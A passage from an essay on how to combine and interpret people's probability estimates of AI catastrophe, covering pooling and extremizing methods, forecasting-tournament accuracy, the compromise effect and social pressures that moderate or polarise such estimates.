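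Bates replied that there might be no principled reason to prefer either mean here, and that both were poor substitutes for the whole distribution of results. The model gave about a one in three chance that the risk was below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that it was above 35%. Someone deciding which safety projects to fund might well want to know that. But the contest asked for fair betting odds, and the commenter was right about those. Bates presented the results as the chances of living in a safer or a more dangerous world, and if you don't know which world you are in, the probability of disaster is the arithmetic mean of the risks across them.

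The commenter would still use geometric pooling to combine different people's estimates of each step. He would then work out the distribution of total risk those estimates imply and take its arithmetic mean. This seems a sensible way to use both methods, but you first have to decide whether two numbers represent two people's readings of the evidence or two ways the world might be.

### Extremizing

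Arithmetic and geometric pooling both give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be a mistake. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of different forecasts is always suboptimal, because no body of information about the outcome would lead to it. Forecasters often respond by extremizing, or pushing the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1.

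*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) explains why this can help. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose evidence supports 2% can mistakenly say 12% but not −8%, so random mistakes push the average up near the bottom of the scale and down near the top. Using the median avoids this.

The other reason, which affects the median too, is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows and so sensibly gives a less extreme probability. If several people each say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

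A common way to extremize is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. If two people both say 60%, each has odds of 1.5, and the geometric mean of their odds is also 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power of 2 gives 2.25, or 69%. This is the same as multiplying their odds together, which is right if both started from 50% and their evidence is separate. A power of 1 leaves the forecast at 60%, which is right if they have the same evidence. Most groups are somewhere between these two cases, because their evidence partly overlaps.

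*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a similar method, with one adjustable parameter, on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. The method beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that a power chosen after the answers are known may fit past questions better than future ones. In the Metaculus comparison, a power of 2.5 made the simple geometric mean slightly worse.

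For AI risk, the choice of which point to move away from is even more important. Researchers usually extremize forecasts away from 50%, but Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue for moving them away from the probability that all the forecasters started with. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. Averaging two such forecasts counts the dry climate twice, once for each forecaster, and extremizing removes the double counting.

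With a power of 1.5, moving the pooled figure of 1.7% away from 50% lowers it to about 0.23%. But if both groups had started from 0.1%, moving the figure away from that would raise it to about 6.7%. A sceptic and a worried person could apply the same correction to the same pooled estimate and end up further apart than before.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how the right combined forecast depends on what the forecasters know. Suppose two engineers each test two AI systems and find all of them unsafe. By Laplace's rule, each gives the next system a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, chance of being unsafe. If they tested different systems, someone who knew about all four would say (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. If they tested the same two, 75% is still right.

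Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. Suppose both engineers have read about the same two unsafe systems, and each has also privately tested a different safe one. Each says 60%, so the average is 60%. Together they know of two unsafe systems and two safe ones, which gives 50%. The average is too high because the published cases influenced both estimates, while each private test influenced only one. Lichtendahl and colleagues call the correction for this anti-extremizing. It may be needed for AI risk, where many people have read the same few books and heard about the same incidents.

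### When the answer lies outside everyone's range

Suppose a prize is hidden in one of three boxes. Ana has looked in the first and found it empty, so she gives the third a 50% chance. Ben has looked in the second and found it empty, so he also gives the third a 50% chance. If they tell each other what they found, they'll know that the prize is in the third box, even though neither had put the chance above 50%.

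Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call it synergy when people's opinions support each other in this way and justify a credence higher than any of them had before. Splitting the difference can never produce it. They propose a different rule, called Upco, for two people with credences p and q:

new credence = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Upco multiplies your odds by the other person's. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that, for opinions about objective chances, this in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours, even if you never hear what it is. The formula assumes that you both started from 50%. If you both started from some other probability, you divide the product by the starting odds so that the starting point counts only once.

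Now suppose two people with independent evidence each report a 5% chance of an AI disaster. Odds of 5% are 1 to 19. If they both started from 0.1%, or 1 to 999, each has found evidence that multiplied the odds by about 53. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by about 2,765, which takes them from 1 to 999 to about 2.8 to 1. If they both started from 50%, each has found evidence that divided the odds by 19, and together it divides them by 361. The joint answer depends on where they started:

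| Both started from | Joint answer after both report 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 0.3% |

Any pooling rule that stays within the range of reported opinions gives 5% in all these cases, because both people reported 5%. That answer is correct only if neither person's evidence changed their estimate at all.

Real experts are not this independent, so the table doesn't show that the risk is 73%. Two AI researchers who moved from 0.1% to 5% have probably read many of the same papers, and multiplying the odds of all 1,321 people who answered the 2023 survey question would give an absurd result. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco only as a shortcut for people who can't do the full calculation, and they describe variants for groups with shared background knowledge. Many people also couldn't say what probability they started from.

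The calculation is still a serious problem for anyone who is reassured when people agree on a moderately low number. Suppose many people each put the risk at 5%. If they began by thinking the idea was ridiculous and each found a different reason to take it seriously, our own estimate should be higher than 5%, but if they began undecided and each found a different reason for calm, it should be lower. We could distinguish these cases by surveying people about what they thought before they studied the subject and what changed their minds.

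### How accurate the tournament forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check how well combining forecasts had worked. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. Choosing the right kind of participant mattered much less, since the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily have been chance. All the groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

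Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change formula, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the trend formula. The questions favored both formulas, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

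Progress in AI was not slow. The tournament asked about performance on three tests of language models and about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, knowledge of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
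| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On every question, both groups gave the actual result less than a 50% chance. Averaging their forecasts would have given about 17%, which is worse than using the experts' forecasts alone. A forecast midway between the two groups in 2022 would have been too low, because the truth was beyond even the more confident group's forecast.

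These results are limited evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI, because all four questions depended mostly on how quickly language models improved. A person who gave fast progress a 10% chance could have been surprised by all four results at once, and 10% chances do come up. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a combined probability of about 1 in 32,000, and we could conclude that something was badly wrong with their view. Both groups also erred in the opposite direction on green technology, where they were too optimistic and the superforecasters were closer. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

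Faster progress also doesn't translate directly into a higher p(doom). In Growiec and Prettner's formula, it raises the probability that AI able to outperform people arrives within the period, but it is not evidence about whether such an AI would take over or what goals it would have.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. People who pool estimates of extinction risk therefore can't use these accuracy scores to justify giving more weight to either the worried or the unworried forecasters. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

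### Forecasts for 2025

In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran a newer check, covering a shorter period and a different group of people. It analysed 421 people's forecasts of how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most had come to the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

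| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
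| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These medians were mostly accurate, and the errors went in both directions. The forecasters had some help, since a new OpenAI model called o3 had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% near the start of the survey. One year is also much easier to predict than three. Still, they expected barely half the revenue that the companies reached, even though they were more convinced than most people that AI would soon transform the world.

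Epoch AI also found that people who disagreed about when AI would surpass humans at every task were about equally good at predicting the next year of AI. Those who expected it after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

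## The compromise effect, and whether it extends from choices to beliefs

People who combine opinions tend to average too little, but people choosing between products often favour the middle one. Marketing researchers use the term "compromise effect" for the support an option gains when a new alternative makes it the middle one. The effect is a form of extremeness aversion, a reluctance to choose options at the ends of a range. If people estimate AI risk in the same way, someone could settle on a figure because it falls between the others on offer.

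### Calculators, batteries and cameras

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, gave 372 business students a series of imaginary purchases. In one, they chose between $12 calculators that differed in two ways. Those with more functions were also more likely to need a repair within two years. Each student saw three neighbouring models from a row of five. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, give the share of students who chose each one:

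| Functions and chance of repair | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 functions, 1% | 5% | | |
| 16 functions, 3% | 48% | 26% | |
| 24 functions, 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions, 7% | | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions, 9% | | | 24% |

The 16-function calculator got 48% of the choices when it was the middle option and 26% when it had the fewest functions. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because hardly anyone wanted the 8-function model in the first set. A fairer comparison counts only the students who chose 16 or 24 functions, since both sets included those models. Of these students, 51% chose the 16-function model when it was in the middle, and 37% chose it when the 24-function model was in the middle. Ordinary competition should have raised that share instead, because a 32-function calculator mostly competes with the 24-function one.

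Across five kinds of product, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when the option was in the middle, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant.

The test with calculator batteries was cleaner, because every student had the same two to choose from. One lasted 12 hours and had a 2% chance of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours and had a 4% chance. Some students also read about a third battery that they couldn't buy. When the third battery lasted 10 hours, 66% of them chose the 12-hour one, compared with only 40% when it lasted 16 hours.

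Simonson and Tversky used real cameras from a shop catalogue. Offered Minoltas at $169.99 and $239.99, people split evenly. When a second group could also choose one at $469.99, 22% took the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two, the share taking the $239.99 camera rose from 50% to 72%. If buyers had a fixed ranking of the cameras, that share should have fallen, because the expensive model would have drawn most of its buyers from the $239.99 camera, the one most like it.

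The aversion can apply to only one end of the range. People offered cassette players at $39.99 and $149.99 again split almost evenly, 51% to 49%. Adding one at $64.99 cut the cheapest player's share to 9%, but cut the most expensive player's share only to 43%. Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern with binoculars and dental insurance, and suggest that buyers mind having the lowest quality more than paying the highest price.

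### Why the middle gains

One explanation is that a middle choice is easy to defend. In a pilot study with 147 students, Simonson told some that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for their reasons, and he promised the others confidentiality. The compromise effect was stronger among the students who expected to be evaluated. In the main study, however, the difference averaged only 2.6 percentage points and could easily have been chance. Simonson thinks the instructions may have been less convincing at two of the three universities.

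He also asked 100 other students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. They expected a middle choice to attract less criticism, but not to be easier to justify. When asked whom they would be more likely to criticise, 65 picked a person who tends to avoid middle options and 35 picked a person who tends to choose them. Some described the second person as "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity". So the middle may be attractive because people expect less criticism for choosing it, even when they don't find it easier to justify.

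People seem to choose the middle option after some thought, rather than out of laziness. When Simonson had graduate students think aloud as they chose, 71% of their middle choices took more words than the median for all choices, compared with 32% of their other choices. Many students had weighed both features without reaching a clear preference, then used the middle position to break the tie.

A second explanation, from Simonson and Tversky, is that buyers give disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size. Suppose three products score 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2 on two features, and a buyer counts each point of disadvantage double. The middle product is one point better than either end product on one feature and one point worse on the other, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1 in each comparison and −2 in total. Each end product also scores −1 against the middle one, but it scores 2 −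 4 = −2 against the opposite end, for a total of −3. The buyer therefore prefers the middle product. If the buyer sees only the middle product and one end product, each scores −1 and they tie.

The third explanation makes the effect look more sensible. *Extending Compromise Models* summarises a theory that shoppers know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product matches them, so they treat the range on sale as information about what other people want. Someone who drinks about as much coffee as most people, but doesn't know how many millilitres that is, can reasonably order the medium cup. This can't be the whole explanation, because Simonson and Tversky got the same result with cameras after both groups had looked through five models, including all three from the test. The extra option still changed their choices, even though both groups knew the same things about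 the market.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

*The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011) combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies. On average, when an option became the middle one, it gained both in its share of all choices and relative to its existing rival. The effect was similar for undergraduates and other participants, but it varied a lot with the design of the experiment. For example, the relative gain tended to be smaller when people had to trade price against quality.

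The same team's *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) covers 142 observations and also finds a robust effect. But the effect's strength varied with the researchers' methods by up to three times its average size, and three common ways of measuring it sometimes led to contradictory conclusions about what makes it stronger. Applying Simonson's 17.5 points to another kind of decision would therefore be a mistake.

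According to Neumann and colleagues, Simonson argued in 2008 that these reversals are so easy to produce that researchers may have overstated how much people make up their preferences on the spot. Most of the experiments offer two or three products described by two features, which makes the middle one easy to spot. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 participants, in which people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. A larger set may have several options near each end, so none stands out as the extreme one. An estimate of 90% may likewise feel less extreme to someone who has also heard 80%, 95% and 99%.

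People also differ in how often they choose the middle. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes an unpublished experiment in which nearly 200 people chose baseball tickets, ice cream and binoculars from sets of three. Young adults took the middle option 41% of the time and older participants nearly 61%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Some of them may have preferred the middle option on its merits. The article also describes other research which found that people who value moderation in life choose the middle more often. This is weak evidence that the habit could extend beyond shopping.

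The option people see as the compromise isn't always the one in the middle. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, gave 360 students products whose two features were rated on the same scale, so that a product could be "balanced" by scoring, say, 60 on both. The middle product's share depended on whether it had a balanced competitor:

| Set of three products | Share choosing the middle product |
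|---|---|
| No balanced product | 44% |
| Balanced product at one end | 21% |
| Balanced product in the middle | 59% |

When the balanced product was at one end, more than half the students chose it. Adding a third product normally raised the middle product's share relative to its old rival by 6.1 points, but adding a balanced product at the end lowered that share by 12.3 points.

A credence of 50% has a similar balance, since it gives disaster and survival the same probability. It might look like the compromise even to someone who has only heard estimates between 1% and 50%, although it is the highest of those. One participant in Chernev's second experiment explained a balanced choice by writing, "because it's 50-50, you can't go wrong". That is reasonable for a camera with two equally good features, but a forecast of 50% would be far off if the evidence pointed to 2% or 98%.

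### From products to facts

A shopper who takes the middle calculator may be choosing sensibly. She doesn't know how much she will use the extra functions or how much a repair would annoy her, and the middle model limits her possible regret. Her choice only has to suit her, but a belief about AI risk has to be accurate, and whether AI will cause a disaster doesn't depend on which estimates she has heard. Those estimates can be evidence, but a figure's position in the middle of them isn't evidence that it is correct.

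People can still avoid extremes when they answer factual questions, as they do when they choose what to buy. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports seven experiments with a total of 5,279 participants. Most of the experiments asked for forecasts. In one, participants saw an expert's prediction of the total points in a basketball game, such as 206, and then made their own. The last digit of their phone number determined how far they could move from the expert's prediction, from 6 points for a 0 to 15 points for a 9.

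Of the people with a limit of 15 points, 57% moved by at least 6, compared with 44% of those with a limit of 6. The limit shouldn't have affected this share, because someone who wanted to move by 10 but could move by only 6 would presumably have moved by 6. Six points apparently felt more extreme when it was the maximum. The participants knew that the limit came from their phone number, and the bonus for accuracy gave people with the tighter limit more reason to move the full 6 points.

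The researchers then checked whether people were just reacting to different numbers on the screen by showing everyone the same scale, with buttons only under the answers each person could choose. Of those limited to 5 points, 19% moved by at least 5, compared with 39% of those limited to 14. The last experiment had no limit. Participants said whether the number of hits in a baseball game would be within a certain distance of an expert's prediction, then made their own forecast. They moved away from the expert's prediction by 2.8 hits on average when that distance was 1 hit, and by 4.0 when it was 9.

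This is good evidence that extremeness aversion can affect beliefs about facts, even when people earn money for being right. But in these experiments, an answer was "extreme" if it was far from the expert's figure, wherever that figure lay. The same aversion could therefore draw some people toward the middle of the scale and keep others near an end. For example, someone who first hears that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or 95% might stay close to that figure.

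None of these experiments was about AI risk, and points in a basketball game are much more familiar than the probability of something that has never happened. It is plausible that the compromise effect influences people's estimates of p(doom), but these results don't show that it does, or by how much. Researchers could test this by giving one group estimates of 1% and 50%, giving another group those two plus 99%, and asking both groups for their own estimates. Participants would have to know that the 99% was generated randomly, such as by a dice roll, because a real expert's estimate might give them a good reason to change their minds.

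### What a third voice does to the middle

Suppose the effect does carry over, and the public debate has one camp at 1% and another at 50%. Someone at 50% is the alarmist in that debate. If a third camp arrives at 99% with no new evidence, the same person becomes the moderate. A new camp on the other side would do the same for the sceptics:

| Estimates in the debate | Midpoint of lowest and highest | Mean | Median |
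|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1%, 50% and 99% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001%, 1% and 50% | 25% | 17% | 1% |

The camera experiment gives an idea of how this could shift opinion. If the public started out evenly split between 1% and 50%, and the arrival of the 99% camp affected them as the $469.99 Minolta affected buyers, the share at 50% would rise to 72% among those the new camp did not persuade. Their average estimate would rise from 25.5% to about 36%. Real opinions about AI would probably move less, since Simonson and Tversky expect weaker effects when people have settled preferences.

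In a larger group, the mean is usually easier to move this way than the median. Suppose nine people give estimates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. Their mean is about 15% and their median is 10%. A tenth person who says 99% raises the mean to 23.5% but the median only to 12.5%. If the tenth person had said 60%, the mean would have been 19.6% and the median still 12.5%. Any estimate above 15% would give the same median, because the two middle estimates would still be 10% and 15%, but each extra point would raise the mean.

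The median is less dependable when a group has split into two camps. If four people say 1% and four say 50%, both the mean and the median are 25.5%. Adding one person who says 99% raises the mean to about 34% but the median to 50%, because the fifth-lowest of the nine answers comes from the more worried camp. Adding someone who says 51% instead would raise the median by the same amount. This matters for AI risk because Field's research suggests that expert opinion clusters at two ends.

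### Do radicals make moderates look reasonable?

Social movements may already benefit from something like a third voice. One theory is that a movement's radical flank, the members who use more extreme tactics, makes its moderates look reasonable. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested this in *The Radical Flank* with invented newspaper articles about protests. The 485 participants in the United Kingdom read about a campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the 455 in the United States read about one against fracking.

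In the first experiment, a radical flank increased support for the moderate activists. In the second, it reduced support for the radicals instead, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. This is some evidence that radicals can help moderates, but the effect is far from dependable.

Radicals can also damage their whole cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. If this applied to AI, a group that blockaded data centres might make the public less willing to listen to anyone worried about AI, including people who put the risk at 10%.

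These experiments measured support for activists and their causes, which isn't the same as belief. A reader could come to prefer the polite opponents of fracking without changing her mind about how dangerous fracking is. The radicals in the articles also behaved differently from the moderates, while someone who puts p(doom) at 99% may be as polite as someone with a moderate estimate. Extreme estimates may still make moderate ones more believable, but the radical flank studies are only indirect evidence for this.

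### A reviewer looks for the middle

One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described seeking a middle position in his own writing. After setting out Yudkowsky and Soares's case and their critics' objections, he concluded by recommending an "outside view" of advanced AI as another powerful technology, like the internet, nuclear energy or biotechnology. A reader replied that he had simply picked one analogy and labelled it the outside view.

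The reviewer admitted that the conclusion was probably the weakest part of his review. He found the two sides hard to reconcile, and thought his conclusion was "an attempt to find a middle ground" that treated AI as "a risky but not world-ending technology". He had asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to write a conclusion, but rejected it as too optimistic because it compared AI to cars and electricity.

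His middle ground was closer to one side than it sounds. The book's main claim is that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and "not world-ending" denies that claim. His conclusion is moderate about how much trouble AI will cause, but it agrees with the critics about extinction. Someone else looking for a middle ground between the same two sides could have arrived at a 40% chance of extinction, so the wish to be in the middle didn't determine which answer he gave.

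He was unusually frank about this, and said he still wasn't sure what to conclude. He now prefers an approach he credits to the AI researcher Chris Olah, which is to spread your probability over different levels of difficulty in making AI safe, then develop techniques for the easy cases first and the harder ones later. That could also produce a middling credence. But he would have to change it if experiments showed that the problem was easier or harder than he had thought, and wouldn't need to change it if someone published a more alarming book with no new arguments.

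## Social pressure toward moderate and toward extreme estimates

People may favor a middle option even when choosing alone, as when a shopper picks the middle camera. Those who expect to explain an opinion to someone else have another reason to moderate it, because a moderate view is unlikely to offend a stranger. Among people who already agree with each other, a more extreme view may be the safest one to express.

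### Moderating before a conversation

In experiments published in 1973 and 1976, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues told people they would soon discuss an issue with someone else. Participants' stated opinions moved toward the middle of the scale before anyone had argued with them, and moved back if the experimenters cancelled the discussion. Cialdini argued that people shift because a middle position makes them look open-minded and is easy to defend whatever the other person thinks.

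Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined experiments in which people learned that someone was about to try to persuade them. They point out that the coming argument usually opposed the participant's own view, so moving toward the middle also meant moving toward the speaker's view. They lean toward the explanation that participants shifted early to avoid feeling gullible later. That explanation works less well when people don't know the other person's view, because they can't agree with it in advance. A 1989 review by Johnson and Eagly found moderation in that situation too, though it covered only five studies.

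In an experiment by Leippe and Elkin (1987), students read either strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Those who expected no discussion found the strong arguments much more persuasive than the weak ones. Those who expected to discuss the exams with a student of unknown views gave moderate opinions whichever arguments they had read. If people formed estimates of AI risk this way, their estimates would hardly change when the evidence did.

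But people don't moderate on every subject. Wood and Quinn found that when a topic mattered to people and had immediate consequences for them, warning them that someone would try to persuade them made them defend their existing view. An AI engineer or a safety researcher may therefore hold to an estimate that someone with less at stake would moderate. These experiments also measured approval and disapproval, not probabilities, so the socially safe p(doom) need not be near 50%. It could be 10% in one group and 1% in another.

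### Answering to an audience

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later helped to run the 2022 forecasting tournament, studied what happens when people have to justify their views. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputes, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their answers in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. Participants who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions produced these averages:

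| Expected audience | Opinion (1 = most conservative, 7 = most liberal) | Complexity of reasoning (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 |

People get a higher complexity score when they recognise several sides of an issue and explain how they relate. An audience with unknown views made people reason in a more balanced way but barely changed their average opinion. Moves inward from both ends could cancel out in the average, but most participants leaned liberal, so a general retreat to the middle should have lowered it by more than 0.12. When people knew the audience's views, their opinions shifted toward those views.

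When participants had to state their opinions first, those opinions no longer shifted significantly toward the audience's. But having to defend them to someone of unknown views lowered the participants' complexity score from 1.64 to 1.39. They spent their effort justifying what they had already said. Someone who has published a p(doom) of 2% or 90% is in a similar position whenever a critic asks about it.

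Accountable people might also just avoid risky answers. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, tested this by asking students to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The average grade was 3.0, and the predictions differed from it by these amounts:

| What participants knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
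| Hours plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours plus further good reasons | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours plus contradictory evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Accountable participants made more extreme predictions when they had several good reasons to. If accountability simply made people cautious, it would have pulled every prediction toward 3.0. Accountable participants went wrong when the description included irrelevant facts, such as how often Robert played tennis, because they tried hard to find meaning in them. One participant took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and would get poor grades.

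A conscientious member of an AI policy panel could reach a middling estimate in the same way, without anyone pressing her to be moderate. She has one strong argument but feels obliged to give some weight to every historical analogy and every remark by a famous scientist, so her estimate ends up closer to the middle than the strong argument warrants.

In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel they have to justify something they have already said or done. Public debate about AI risk rarely meets those conditions, since most people can guess what an audience at a safety conference or an AI company wants to hear.

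### Staying close to other forecasters

Professional forecasters also have careers to protect. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in a 1990 paper on herd behavior that a manager can gain by copying another manager even when his own information gives him reason to think the other is wrong. In their model, skilled managers tend to receive similar information, while unskilled ones receive noise. Employers can't observe skill directly, so they treat agreement as a sign of it.

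As a simplified example, suppose half of all forecasters are skilled, two skilled ones always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. If two forecasters agree, each one's chance of being skilled rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%. The second forecaster to speak therefore looks better if she repeats what the first one said.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers eventually see who was right, which gives managers some reason to use their own information. Nobody could reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, so agreeing with respected colleagues may matter even more in forecasting AI risk. But herding draws people toward whatever their colleagues say, which may not be moderate.

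Some forecasters benefit from standing out instead. In a 1999 study of economic forecasts, Laster, Bennett and Geoum found that forecasters strayed further from the consensus when their employers had more to gain from publicity. Similarly, an author promoting a book about AI could benefit from giving an extreme estimate, while an academic applying for a job could benefit from giving a moderate one.

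### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to make less alarming predictions than the evidence supports. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it comes from scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion, which make dramatic conclusions feel unprofessional.

One of their cases is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any rapid change in how ice sheets flow because scientists didn't understand it well enough. The panel's 2013 report allowed for some faster flow and projected a rise of about 26 to 82 centimetres. Another is ozone loss over the Arctic. In 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open there within weeks. It didn't, and critics accused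 them of scaremongering. Such an experience could make a scientist hesitate before giving another warning.

There are good replies to the charge. Scientists have sometimes overpredicted, as when the panel's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Brysse and her colleagues accept that this happens but think underprediction is more common. Temperature projections have also been fairly accurate. In a 2019 study, Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 and found that 14 were consistent with what happened, after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. And the 2007 panel may have left out rapid ice flow only because it had no reliable way to calculate it.

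An AI researcher who includes only the dangers she can model will give a low estimate, and an outsider can't easily tell whether she is being rigorous or avoiding embarrassment. This problem is worse in AI than in climate science, where researchers could at least compare their projections with readings from thermometers and tide gauges. The norm of restraint also pushes estimates down rather than toward the middle, so it would explain a p(doom) of 1% better than one of 30%.

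### When a group makes its members more extreme

Discussion among like-minded people tends to make their opinions more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. In an experiment that Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie published in 2007, small groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discussed global warming and two other political issues. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The shift also appeared in anonymous answers afterward, so people weren't just saying what they thought the group wanted to hear.

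This happens partly because members hear new arguments. Suppose a group's members know six different reasons to fear AI and two reasons not to, but each person starts with only two or three of the eight. After an hour of discussion, everyone knows all eight, and most of the arguments they have learned are reasons to fear AI. Becoming more worried is reasonable if those eight are a fair sample of the arguments, but not if the people who knew other reassuring ones were absent. The same process could lead an office of AI engineers to dismiss the danger.

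Members may also compete to be good representatives of their group. A high p(doom) can show people who fear AI that someone is serious and hasn't sold out, and laughing at the question can show people who build AI that someone is a sound engineer. A commenter in an online debate about moderates and radicals thought Yudkowsky's confidence made some of his followers more comfortable stating high numbers. That is one person's impression, but it describes a kind of pressure that critics of "the balanced middle" tend to overlook.

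In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These proponents also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people feel freer to look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome won't be known soon enough to embarrass them.

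The pattern of forecasts also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people at most things, and that this is decades away, should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The lack of embarrassing feedback also protects sceptics, since someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.01% won't have to answer for that estimate soon either.

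Misjudging other people's forecasts is harder to explain away, because the organisers could check it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of each group that best predicted what others would say with the fifth that did worst. The figures are for human extinction from any cause by 2100:

| Group | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
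|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

That work treats the gap as a sign that the people with lower estimates plausibly understood their opponents better. But most participants gave low estimates, so a person with a low estimate could have scored well by assuming that everyone shared her view, without understanding any argument for a high estimate. Someone at 30% who made the same assumption would have scored badly.

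In a later project, Rosenberg and colleagues had AI-risk sceptics and worried participants study the question together, the sceptics for a median of 80 hours and the worried group for 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the disagreement persisted, so ignorance of the other side is an unlikely explanation for it. Loyalty might still have played a part, because people can explain an argument accurately and resist it anyway. Participants in the 2022 tournament suspected that strong team identities and fatigue after months of forecasting were among the reasons so few people changed their minds there.

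### Shlegeris and Yudkowsky on moderates

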